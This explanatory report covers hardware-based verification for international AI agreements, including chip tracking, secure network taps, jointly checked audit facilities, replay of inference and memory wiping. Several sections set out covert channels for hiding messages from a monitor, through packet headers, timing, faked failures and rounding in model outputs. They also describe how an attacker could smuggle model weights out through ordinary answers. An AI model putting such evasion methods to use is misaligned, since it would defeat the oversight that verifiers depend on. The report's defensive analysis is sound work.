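The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it that month, calling its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could comply but had never put it in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia did not confirm it.

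On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law, and Congress had not released the final text. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the bill's chances were good.

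Infobae reports that companies could comply with the Act through inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip, and that the system would show where a chip was but could not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which every advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. If passed, that law would bring American requirements much closer to what China said it feared in 2025.

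Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covered more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia would also check sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for customers who failed to comply.

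That coverage is small. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 100,000 would be about 0.5% of them. A location check also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on such remote access in November 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

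### Hardware that the Verifier can monitor but not find

Seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. A cloud company can usually accept this, since its customers may already know where its data centres are. But a military that registered its chips would give its rival a list of targets. Harack and colleagues add that an address could help an attacker plan a cyberattack even in peacetime.

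They suggest that less precise location checks might help. A delay-based check is easy to make less precise, because the Prover can hold back every reply until exactly 10 milliseconds have passed. The Prover would also have to hide the reply's route through the network. The Verifier would then learn from the timing only that the chip was within 1,500 km, an area of about 7 million square kilometres. But a circle that large crosses a border almost anywhere on Earth, so the check might no longer prove which country the chip was in.

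For the most sensitive sites, Harack and colleagues propose putting a small data centre in an ordinary shipping container and not tracking its location. Engineers from both parties would inspect the hardware in a shared facility, close the container and switch on sensors that detect tampering. The Prover could then take it anywhere. The container would keep sending signed messages through the Prover's own network, which would disguise where they came from. If the messages stopped for longer than an agreed time, the Prover would have to bring the container back for another inspection.

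The Verifier would know what the chips were and whether they followed the rules, but not where they were. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and identify three difficulties.

The sensors could reveal the location, because a recording of sounds or electromagnetic signals may contain clues about the surroundings. The Prover could reduce this risk with shielding, less sensitive sensors and software that releases only an agreed result. However, less sensitive sensors may also miss someone opening the container.

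Repairs are awkward because nobody may open the container outside the shared facility. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a container with 500 chips would need about two replacement chips a year. Spares could cover that, but pumps, cables and power supplies also break.

Militaries might also refuse to commit to a detailed record of everything their computers do. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could allow hidden containers to be used only for running finished models, and require new models to be developed in large data centres at known addresses. A state that began to leave the agreement would expose its development sites to attack but keep some of its hidden computers, so its rival would have less to gain from striking first.

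Hiding the locations of registered containers would make illegal ones harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A container with a few hundred chips uses far less power than that. If the Verifier's spies found one, they could not tell from the outside whether it was registered under the agreement. The Verifier could put a landmark server next to it and ask the Prover for an immediate signed reply, which a registered container could give without revealing anything new about its location. But the request would reveal that the Verifier had found the container, and the Prover might work out how.

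## Recording a data centre's traffic as hashes

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is training a forbidden model there. To learn about the chip's work without relying on the chip itself, the Verifier can record the traffic on the data centre's network cables. This traffic is worth recording because a secret computation is of little use to the Prover if its results never leave the building.

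Harack and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as an alternative to confidential computing. In their version, networking hardware commits to all the traffic, and inspectors confirm that the building contains no other networking hardware. They think these commitments could in theory be as credible as those from a trusted chip, but left open how difficult, expensive and slow it would be to install the equipment at scale. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for such equipment, the Secure Gateway Device.

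### Where the device sits

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world "north-south", and traffic between the machines inside it "east-west". North-south traffic includes customers' questions, the model's answers and commands from the operator's staff. East-west traffic is far heavier, because chips that work together on one model constantly exchange intermediate results.

The Secure Gateway Device is a network tap (a device that copies or records the traffic on a cable) with extra functions. It covers every north-south link, and a large data centre would need many of them working in parallel. Traffic usually arrives from the internet encrypted, so the device sits just inside the point where the operator decrypts it. If the operator also encrypts its internal links, the device records the encrypted data and the Prover keeps the keys for later.

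The device passes the traffic on and sends the Verifier only hashes, which serve as commitments. The Prover stores the readable records and must give an audit facility any that the Verifier later picks.

North-south taps are cheap. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 AI chips would exchange about 600 gigabits a second with the outside world while serving customers. Even with 100 times as much traffic, the parts would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the price of a $9.3 billion data centre. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya mentions that the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 similar devices to capture and timestamp its traffic for legal audits. Unlike a data centre under verification, though, the exchange doesn't have to worry that a rival government might control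 its recording equipment.

### One packet's journey

When a customer asks a chatbot a question, the model produces its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network sends them out in packets. Each packet has a payload, which contains the text, and a header with the information needed to deliver the packet.

Some header fields, such as certain port numbers, can take many different values without affecting delivery. A Prover could hide messages in these fields, and a hash of the payload would not cover them. At 1,000 connections a second, even one hidden bit per connection would leak about 10 MB a day. Each packet therefore passes through an active warden, a component that sets unused padding to zero and replaces the other free values with random ones. The warden keeps a table of the old and new values so that it can deliver the customer's reply to the right place.

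The values have to be random. Fixed values would be simpler, but outsiders could predict them and hijack connections. Neither party can let the other choose the values, because the Prover could again hide messages in its choices, and the Verifier could use its choices to communicate secretly with the warden. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a joint coin flip, in which each party supplies its own random number generator.

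Suppose the warden needs a random four-bit number. The Prover's generator picks 1011 and the Verifier's picks 0110. Each party sends the other a commitment to its number before either reveals it. They then write 0 wherever the two numbers agree and 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. To force a result of 0000, the Prover would have needed to pick 0110 too, but it had to commit before it saw the Verifier's number. The result is therefore random as long as at least one party picks at random. A party could still refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the result, but the other party would notice.

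The generators prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets don't wait for them. The warden must use the numbers in order. Both parties receive a copy of its output, so each can confirm that every field contains the next agreed value.

The timing of the packets, or small variations in the light that carries them, could also encode a message. The device therefore holds the packets briefly and sends them out on a fixed schedule. A 10-millisecond delay would hardly bother a chatbot's customers, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

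The payload also goes to the Verifier's hash processor, which combines a fixed number of packets into one hash. Suppose that number is 150, each packet carries one token, and the model sends out answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. The Prover must record which answers went into which hash. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store, but more work to recompute whenever the Verifier asks about one. A single hash for a whole month of traffic would force the audit facility to repeat a month of computation.

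The hash then passes through another re-timing stage, which the Prover controls. In Cankaya's version, this stage converts the light into an electrical signal and then emits new light, which removes anything the Verifier's processor might have hidden in the original beam. The hash carries no timestamp, because its last digits could also carry hidden information. Instead, both parties note when the hash arrives.

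On the way out, the hash reaches a passive optical splitter, which divides the light between one fibre to the Verifier and another to the Prover. The Prover hashes its own copy of the payload and checks that the result matches the hash it received. A splitter also returns a copy of the re-timed hash to the Verifier's processor, which can then check whether the Prover changed it.

| Step | Fear it answers | How the parties check it |
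| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting headers | The Prover hides messages in free fields | Both compare the fields with the agreed values |
| Joint coin flip | Either party chooses "random" values to send signals | Each commits before seeing the other's number |
| Re-timing the traffic | The Prover hides messages in the timing or the light | Both can observe the outgoing traffic |
| Hashing the payload | The Prover changes its records later, or the Verifier reads them | The Prover recomputes every hash |
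| Re-timing the hashes | The Verifier's processor sends hidden signals | The Verifier compares the hashes before and after |
| Splitting the hash link | The Verifier receives more than hashes | Both inspect the splitter |

### Why no processor needs two parties' trust

Both parties have to trust a sealed guarantee processor, but in the Secure Gateway Device, one party relies on each processor and the other checks its output. Each party can thus bring hardware from its own country.

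If the Verifier's hash processor has a hidden function that replaces a hash with part of a customer's password, the Prover discovers the theft because its own calculation gives a different result. Likewise, if the Prover's re-timing stage replaces a hash, the Verifier's processor detects that the output has changed. These checks work because each input has exactly one correct hash. They would be much less useful for a processor that summarised the traffic, since two processors working correctly could produce different summaries.

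The parties still need to trust the splitters and the other parts that direct the light. In the simplest kind of splitter, the glass cores of two fibres touch, so light passes from one to the other. Cankaya argues that both parties can inspect such a part under a microscope, since it contains no electronics that could follow hidden instructions. If they need to cut one open, they can replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

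However, a splitter lets the Prover detect a leak but not prevent it. By the time the Prover finds a false hash, the Verifier may already have received its 32 bytes. The risk of detection should deter a covert adversary that wants the agreement to continue, but not one that would give up the agreement for a single cryptographic key.

The Verifier's hardware can also leak information by failing on purpose, because whether it fails can carry one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating. They also need a secure way to raise an alarm when the processors disagree, which remains an open problem. The cross-checks would lose much of their benefit if the Prover could suppress the alarm.

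### The Glass Perimeter

A simplified version of Cankaya's working design circulated in 2026 as Glass Perimeter, named after the optical fibres that separate the two parties' electronics. The Verifier has a computer inside the data centre that monitors all outgoing traffic. The computer hashes each answer and signs the hash, but it is not allowed to send any readable data out of the building.

Both the Glass Perimeter and the Secure Gateway Device require the Verifier's hardware to read the payload; in the Secure Gateway Device, the hash processor does this. The Glass Perimeter may sound more intrusive because it makes this access easier to see. The Prover accepts that a rival's computer inside its building will read every customer's answer, and it protects itself by controlling what that computer can send out.

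The Glass Perimeter differs mainly in how the hash leaves. The Verifier's computer passes each hash to the Prover, which checks it against its own calculation before relaying it to the Verifier's headquarters. The Prover can therefore stop a false hash, whereas a splitter alone would only let it detect one. The Prover could delay or withhold a hash, but the signature prevents it from substituting another one unnoticed. This arrangement seems better for a Prover that can't tolerate even a small leak, provided the Verifier treats missing hashes as seriously as false ones.

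The Glass Perimeter treats each answer as a separate file, which makes it easier to explain. In a real stream of packets, the recorder would need more complicated logic to find where one answer ends and the next begins, and every extra function gives an attacker more to exploit. Cankaya prefers a simple tap that hashes slices of traffic without interpreting their contents. The Prover can supply a manifest that lists which slices belong to which answer, and the audit facility can check it later.

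The Glass Perimeter also focuses on stopping the Verifier from stealing data. Its defence against a Prover that hides messages in outgoing traffic is less developed, which is why the Secure Gateway Device needs a warden and a coin flip.

### Guessing the hashes, and storing the records

The Verifier could try to guess what went into a hash, as it could with a short log entry. A typical language model has about 200,000 possible tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the Verifier could try them all.

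Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much text each hash must cover to prevent this. They assume an attacker with a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of specialised Bitcoin hardware, or 5.2 × 10^20 a month. If any token could follow any other, the attacker could try every sequence of up to 3.9 tokens in that time. Real text is more predictable, so they suppose that only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position. The attacker could then guess about

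log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(1,000) ≈ 7 tokens.

They recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. With 100 packets per hash, guessing is no longer a problem, even if each packet carries one token. Unpredictable details in the payload, such as the exact time of the answer, would also make guessing harder.

The Prover has to keep everything that went into the hashes for as long as it may need to prove compliance. In a worst-case example, 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and the software wraps every token in about 200 bytes of formatting. This produces 1,260 petabytes (1.26 billion gigabytes) of readable records a year. Hard drives to store them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. If the device made a separate hash for every token, the Verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes. Grouping 100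 packets per hash would reduce this to 2 petabytes. The Prover could save far more space by compressing its records and leaving out the repetitive formatting.

Privacy and security are therefore bigger obstacles to storage than money. A company that had promised to delete its customers' conversations would have to keep them, perhaps for years, and thieves would have a much larger archive to target. Cankaya notes that the law on keeping such data varies from case to case. An agreement would have to settle how long the Verifier can wait before asking for a record.

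### What could still get out

No gateway is likely to stop every hidden bit, so Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much information could pass through each remaining covert channel. The last column of this table shows how long a Prover would take to send out a 1 TB model through that channel alone.

| Channel | Estimated size | Time to send 1 TB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model outputs, 200,000 chips | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
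| Packet counts, one 100-gigabit link | 1.9 kbit/s | 130 years |
| Faked failures, 200,000 chips | about 1 kbit a day | about 20 million years |

Model outputs are by far the largest problem. As with training records, an audit has to accept small deviations caused by rounding. Cankaya and colleagues use measurements by Rinberg and colleagues to estimate that these deviations could carry about 0.1 bits per token, less than a two-hundredth of what outputs could carry without an audit. At 2,000 tokens a second on each of 200,000 chips, that gives

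0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits a second.

This is a worst case in which every chip runs at full speed and the Prover controls every output. If the Prover controlled only a tenth of the outputs, sending the model would take about 23 days, which would still be far too fast for an agreement meant to last years.

One remedy is to make reruns exact, so that the audit need not accept any deviations. The Prover would need to log details such as the software version, the random seeds and which requests the chips processed together. Exact results are already possible under fixed conditions. In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that gives identical results even when the number of requests processed together changes, supposedly with little loss of speed. However, a treaty would have to cover many different models and machines.

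Alternatively, the warden could add just enough noise to hide the rounding differences, then choose each token itself. The data centre would send it about 50 candidate tokens and wait for its choice. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to add only microseconds to the roughly 30 milliseconds it takes to generate a token. But the warden would then take part in writing every answer, which some companies might find harder to accept than stricter record-keeping.

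Timing is easier to control. The 1.9 kbit/s in the table includes only what can be sent through the number of packets leaving in each 10-millisecond interval, and their order could carry much more. If the warden fixes both the number of packets per connection and their order, only the opening and closing of connections can still carry a message.

The estimate for faked failures is based on the ordinary failure rate of AI hardware. Meta's training of Llama 3 had about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 interruptions a day. Each could carry about 13 bits, or about 1,250 bits a day in total. The Verifier can look for suspicious failure rates in the recorded traffic, and the warden could also add false failures to mask any signal.

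A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text. That is far too little to steal a model, but it could be enough for a short answer from a secret model, such as whether to buy or sell. The smaller channels therefore still matter if the Prover can do forbidden work inside the building and needs to get only the result out.

Cankaya roughly estimates that a total of 100 bits a second could pass through well-controlled north-south taps. Nobody has yet tested this estimate on real data centre traffic, and it can hold only if the parties largely close the output channel. He considers the true value the most important unknown in deciding whether these taps are enough on their own.

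### Parts that exist, and a device that doesn't

Nobody has built and tested the complete gateway, but engineers have built many of its parts separately. These include wardens that handle 100 gigabits a second, the most advanced of which uses a reprogrammed commercial network switch. Nobody has yet made a warden wired directly into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user sets after manufacture, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need one. A supplier wouldn't know the final circuit, so it would be harder for them to plant a useful backdoor.

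Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled only about 39 million bits a second, less than a thousandth of the capacity of one 100-gigabit link. They expect a small demonstration to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months. A single AI server with a gateway and a checking computer would be enough to show whether the parts work together. The harder test would be to let skilled attackers try to defeat the system. Engineers also have to work out how to install the taps securely and power them.

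All of this assumes that the gateway is the only way out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* lists what intercepted traffic could prove, including that a data centre runs only approved models and that nobody has swapped in a decoy for a safety test. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya works.) But a Prover could bypass the gateway by communicating with its machines by radio or through the power lines, or by having an employee carry out a disk. The security system therefore has to stop the owner from communicating with its own computers outside the gateway, whereas most security systems protect a building from outsiders.

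Cankaya proposes guards, cameras and sensors that detect suspicious radio signals or sounds. The Verifier would install the sensors, which could send out only an alarm. The Prover would therefore have to accept a lot of foreign equipment and supervision, even though no inspector would see its data.

### Work that stays inside

The gateway does not prevent hidden computation. The Prover could train a secret model on spare chips and keep it in storage, and the gateway would have nothing to record until the results came out. It also doesn't restrict covert messages coming in. Customers' questions and uploaded files can contain almost anything, so hidden instructions and data could reach the chips without breaking any rule the gateway enforces.

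If the Prover later used the secret model to answer customers, a rerun with the declared model would give different answers, which could expose the secret model. The Verifier can also compare the recorded work with what the chips can do. Suppose a data centre can produce 200 million tokens a second but its records account for only 120 million. North-south traffic alone can't show whether the remaining capacity is idle because customers are asleep or is being used for a secret training run.

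Taps on the east-west network would help, because large computations need many chips to exchange data. Cankaya estimates that taps would cost 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's total cost for the links to storage and 0.2–1.5% for the optical links between AI chips. The links between chips carry so much data that the taps could record only random samples. Copper cables, which connect chips over short distances, are even harder to monitor, because a passive splitter works only with light. The Verifier would need the manufacturers' help to monitor them, and Cankaya expects that production could not begin for at least a year.

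These gaps are growing as companies connect more chips in tightly linked groups. Google's groups can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a whole training run for a leading model might never cross a tap placed between groups. Training is also harder to monitor with the basic design than serving customers is, because a few hundred chips can serve a model behind one gateway, while a large training run needs either a much bigger monitored area or taps on the internal network.

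Cankaya also suggests testing what is in the machines' memory. The Verifier would fill a computer's memory with random data and then demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a very short time. A computer that can answer from its own memory has no room left there for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives hours, so the Prover would lose some computing time. The Verifier must also be able to tell whether the computer answered from its own memory or fetched the data from a neighbouring server, which would delay the answer by perhaps a microsecond or two. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can detect this difference.

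## A jointly checked facility for examining secret records

A gateway's hashes stop the Prover from changing its records later, but they can't show whether the recorded work was allowed. Checking that requires examining the text, the model and the settings behind the hashes. The Prover won't let the Verifier's staff examine them, and the Verifier won't trust the Prover's own account of them. Harack et al. and Cankaya therefore give the job to computers in a facility that both parties have checked, but they propose different locations for the facility.

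### In a neutral country or in the Prover's building

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre run by a third state or an international institution. Engineers from both parties would inspect and monitor it, and nothing would go in or out unless both parties agreed. The Prover could send its records there encrypted and deliver the keys separately. The facility would use confidential computing to check the records, and both parties would read the code before it ran.

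Cankaya puts his "auditing environment" inside the Prover's facility, so that confidential records never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The environment might fill only three server racks. It has three separate groups of machines with different suppliers, hardware and software. The Prover trusts one group, the Verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last, so the design doesn't need a chip that both the Prover and the Verifier trust.

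| Risk | Neutral data centre | The Prover's building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seizure | The host state could take both parties' data | The Prover could take the Verifier's equipment and tests |
| Theft | Records travel abroad, and one building holds many secrets | Records stay at home, but the Verifier's machines read them there |
| Withdrawal | The Prover loses any computers it keeps there | The Prover can end audits at once and lose nothing |

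The host country could seize the neutral facility by force. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that each party might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device there without asking the other. A Prover about to fail an audit could abuse this right, but the Verifier would still have the hashes and could demand that the Prover bring the same records to another facility.

Auditing in the Prover's building better protects the data from theft in transit, but each data centre would need its own auditing environment. Each environment is another place where the Verifier's equipment might leak secrets. Cankaya mentions a shared facility as an alternative, but this would again require a safe way to move the data.

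Harack and colleagues suggest that rival states could gradually move some of their AI computers to neutral territory, in step with each other. A state that left the agreement would then forfeit those machines, a deterrent that a facility used only to examine records would not provide.

The better location depends on whose secrets are more valuable. A Prover that must show a military model obeys fairly general rules has much more to lose than the Verifier, and will want the audit on its own territory. If the Verifier's tests are dangerous or hard to replace, a neutral site is easier to justify.

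### One audit from challenge to result

Suppose the Verifier picks hash number 4,812,077, which a gateway issued in March. Its request for the record enters Cankaya's auditing environment through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction, so the Verifier can't extract anything through the same cable. The link has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. The Prover also puts splitters on the fibre to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

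The Prover supplies the packets that produced the hash, the manifest entry that describes them, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation. All three groups of machines receive the same data and hash the packets independently. If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, the Prover fails the audit without anyone having to run a model.

If the hashes match, each group reassembles the packets into, say, a customer's question and a 120-token answer. It then runs the declared model on the question again. A different answer could mean that the Prover described the computation falsely or that some equipment failed, so it leads to an investigation. If the answer is the same, screening software checks whether the computation followed the rule, for example whether the model was on an approved list.

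The machines then compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the facility unless they agree. This effectively gives each party a veto. A Prover that expected to fail, for example, could make its own machines disagree. But a disagreement triggers an investigation, in which the third party's machines would provide another result to compare.

An agreed result leaves through the same kind of re-timing stage and splitter as a gateway's hashes, so both parties see exactly what went out. If the audit found no problem, the output can be just the hashes the Verifier asked about, which both parties already have. Otherwise, it can list the hashes of the suspicious records.

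The parties can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater has to fool programs that haven't been written yet. They may disagree about how long to wait before the first examination. Harack and colleagues expect Verifiers to want a short delay, because a violation continues until someone finds it, and Provers to want a longer one for security.

### Using a fast machine without trusting it

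No device is both fast enough to replay a large model and simple enough to check. Cankaya proposes giving each party two machines, a small trusted device (the instructor) that controls a fast untrusted one (the executor).

The instructor sends the executor the model and the inputs but withholds the result that the Prover claimed. The executor runs the model and returns its own result, which the instructor compares with the claimed one. Suppose China is checking an American data centre and has to use Nvidia chips that it suspects have hidden functions. A rigged chip with access to the claimed result could return it without doing any work. Because the result is withheld, the chip can match it only by doing the calculation.

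This works only if nothing in the inputs reveals the expected answer. A rigged executor can also return nonsense, which would make an honest Prover appear to have cheated. To check for this, the instructor could repeat the calculation on a different make of chip. The executor also handles the Prover's weights, so it has to stay behind the same barriers as everything else in the room.

A research prototype called TrustGuard shows how small the trusted part can be. Its "sentry" sits between an untrusted processor and the outside world, repeats the processor's arithmetic, and holds back any output it hasn't checked. The sentry's circuit was described in 3,543 lines of code, short enough that mathematicians might be able to prove it correct. However, TrustGuard assumes one sentry that everybody trusts, and rival states would each need their own.

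### Why the same model gives different answers

Rounding complicates replay here, as it does with training. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a tiny rounding difference can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then be completely different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who ran one prompt through the same model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they always took the highest-scoring token.

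Much of the variation comes from other customers' requests. A server processes many requests in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. In one widely used program, repeated runs gave identical values, but changing the batch size changed them by about 0.0000001 at standard precision and 0.0001 at half precision. In a program that used a compressed 8-bit format, the other inputs in the batch could change a value by as much as 0.03.

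The same computation under the same conditions can therefore give the same result, but servers don't normally record all the conditions. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that recording them makes exact replay possible without slowing the model down. His system design lists what the Prover has to log:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the compressed format that the server used;
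- how the chips divided the work, both when reading the question and when writing the answer;
- the software versions, including any custom code;
- the batch size at every step.

Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes while the model is running. The Prover also has to avoid software in which parallel parts of a chip update the same value in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya showed that an auditor can reproduce the results to the last bit without owning the same hardware. His software imitates the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips. This would help the three groups of machines in his auditing environment, which have to produce matching results on different hardware.

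Exact replay also makes rounding errors useful as evidence. If a Prover declared a batch of 32 requests but secretly added a 33rd, the extra request might change the rounding in the other 32. An auditor who allowed for small differences could miss that change.

The emulator is a proof of concept that Cankaya has not optimised for speed. He demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion parameters, much smaller than leading models. A slow replay may still be acceptable, because the facility examines only a small sample and has no customers waiting for answers.

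### Measuring differences instead of removing them

Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, allows for small differences but makes it hard to hide anything in them. It relies on the way many systems choose the next token, which is to add a random number to each candidate's score and pick the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a Verifier with the same seed can reproduce them.

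Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The next conference will be in ...". These numbers are invented:

| Candidate | Model's score | Random number | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| Paris | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Rome | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The Verifier's replay picks London. For whatever token the Prover recorded, the Verifier calculates

difference = highest total − total of the recorded token.

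London gives 0 and Paris gives 0.1, which could come from rounding if honest machines vary that much. Rome gives 2.9, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The Verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the result with a range measured beforehand on honest equipment.

In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues also tried to detect a model whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits each, which makes a model cheaper to run. With 300 tokens to examine, the compressed model looked more suspicious than the honest one in over 99.9% of comparisons.

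The Verifier can feed the whole recorded answer through the model at once, which is typically three to five times as fast as generating it again. This also prevents an early difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison. But it reveals the Prover's answer to the executor, so the instructor has to withhold something else, such as a record of the model's internal values.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a second method, Activation-DiFR, that compares short fingerprints of those internal values. It detected the 4-bit compression from only two tokens. A serious gap is that a Prover could write any message itself, run it through the declared model and record valid fingerprints. The fingerprints would show that the model processed the message but not that it wrote it, so an audit also needs the token check.

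The token check becomes less sensitive when honest machines vary more. With two types of Nvidia chip in the honest baseline, it had trouble detecting a slight increase in one model's randomness setting. The parties also need to control the seeds. A Prover that could choose among 1,024 seeds for each answer could hide 10 bits in each choice, and the replay would still match. A joint coin flip like the gateway's would prevent this.

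### Limiting what answers can smuggle out

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a cheater could hide in the remaining differences. It considers an attacker who controls a company's server and hides pieces of the model in ordinary answers. A separate verification server replays answers with the same seeds and estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token. To avoid detection, the attacker can use only tokens that rounding might have produced anyway.

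The check was tested on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the capacity available without the check. If a server sent out 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The 200,000-chip data centre discussed earlier could still leak a model in a few days, because it produces far more text.

The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, while the introduction gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. If these are rates per audited record, an audit of 3,200 honest records would produce up to 32 false alarms at the higher rate, compared with about one in every three such audits at the lower rate. An agreement could probably survive the lower rate but not the higher one.

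The setting also differs from a treaty because Rinberg and colleagues want to protect a company from an intruder, and the company willingly gives its verification server the model and the seeds. Between states, the same check would have to run inside the audit facility. The check also wouldn't stop a model from revealing its own weights if that were its normal behaviour, because the replay would produce the same answer.

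### How much a thousand results reveal

The facility has to keep the Prover's secrets from the Verifier while still releasing results. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so 1,000 audits reveal at most 1,000 bits. A 1 TB model contains 8 trillion bits, so leaking all of it through the results would take about 22 million years at 1,000 audits a day.

The Verifier usually learns even less, because a result that it expected tells it little. If each audit has a 99% chance of passing, the average information per audit is

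−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits,

or about 81 bits for all 1,000.

But some secrets are small enough for a single result to reveal. If the screening software failed every record that mentioned a particular submarine, one result could reveal that the Prover was interested in it. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one item among about a million (2²⁰), such as one customer on a long list. The parties therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers. The Prover can insist on reading the screening software before it runs, and random sampling stops the Verifier from choosing a particular record.

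They also have to agree on the exact form and timing of every output. If the facility could release a result in any of 1,024 seconds, the choice of second could carry another 10 bits. More detailed results also reveal more. In Agentic Witnessing, a protocol that Cankaya cites, an AI model reads private files and returns only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Four possible answers can carry two bits, twice as many as pass or fail, but they distinguish a clear violation from a doubtful case.

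As at the gateway, the parties also have to limit faults, because a deliberate fault could be a signal. Suppose they allow up to five faults in 1,000 audits before they investigate. There are about 8.3 trillion ways to choose which audits fail, so the pattern could carry about 43 bits, which is too little to steal a model but enough for a short password. A stricter limit would reduce the leak but cause more investigations of ordinary breakdowns.

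Software may not be able to settle every case. Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors see selected records and send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that observers can see from far outside. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code under tight controls. But nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, so Harack and colleagues discuss precautions ranging from a ban on working for any state or leading AI company for some years to living in an isolated location. They think the extreme version would be unworkable in most cases.

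### Wiping the machines

The parties can wipe a computer's memory, but the Prover needs proof that the Verifier's machines have kept nothing. The parties could use the test that Cankaya proposes for data centres, which is to fill the memory with random data and then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. The data must be random because a machine could compress data with a pattern and hide a secret in the freed space.

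If a machine set aside 1% of its memory for something else, 500 questions would expose it with probability

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

In a 1 TB memory, that 1% is 10 GB, so the test is good at finding a copied model. But a stolen encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and random questions would almost never cover the place where it was stored. The parties could read back the entire memory instead, but Cankaya notes that flash drives may have leftover capacity that nobody can erase. Destroying the drives would be safer for secrets this small.

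Wiping is easier in an audit facility than in a working data centre, because the parties can disconnect each machine from the others. A disconnected machine can't fetch the right answers from a neighbour, so nobody has to detect a microsecond delay. Earlier researchers designed similar tests for phones and graphics chips, mostly with a timing device very close to the memory.

Amodo Design, an engineering company that also works on network taps, has run a first test of memory wiping specifically for AI verification. Cankaya describes this work as early-stage. The problems he lists as unsolved include designing a general protocol that would suit many types of data and let the Prover keep working mostly as normal.

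### Which parts exist

Nobody has built Cankaya's auditing environment, which is described in a working draft, or the proposed neutral data centre. Engineers have built or tested several of the parts, though usually for an easier purpose.

| Part | What exists |
| --- | --- |
| Releasing only an agreed result | Nuclear information barriers |
| Comparing the outputs of several machines | Routine in aircraft, railways and spacecraft, mainly to catch breakdowns |
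| Small device checking an untrusted processor | TrustGuard prototype |
| Approximate replay | Open-source software, tested on models of up to 30 billion parameters |
| Exact replay | Proof-of-concept emulator |
| Memory wiping for AI verification | First experiments |

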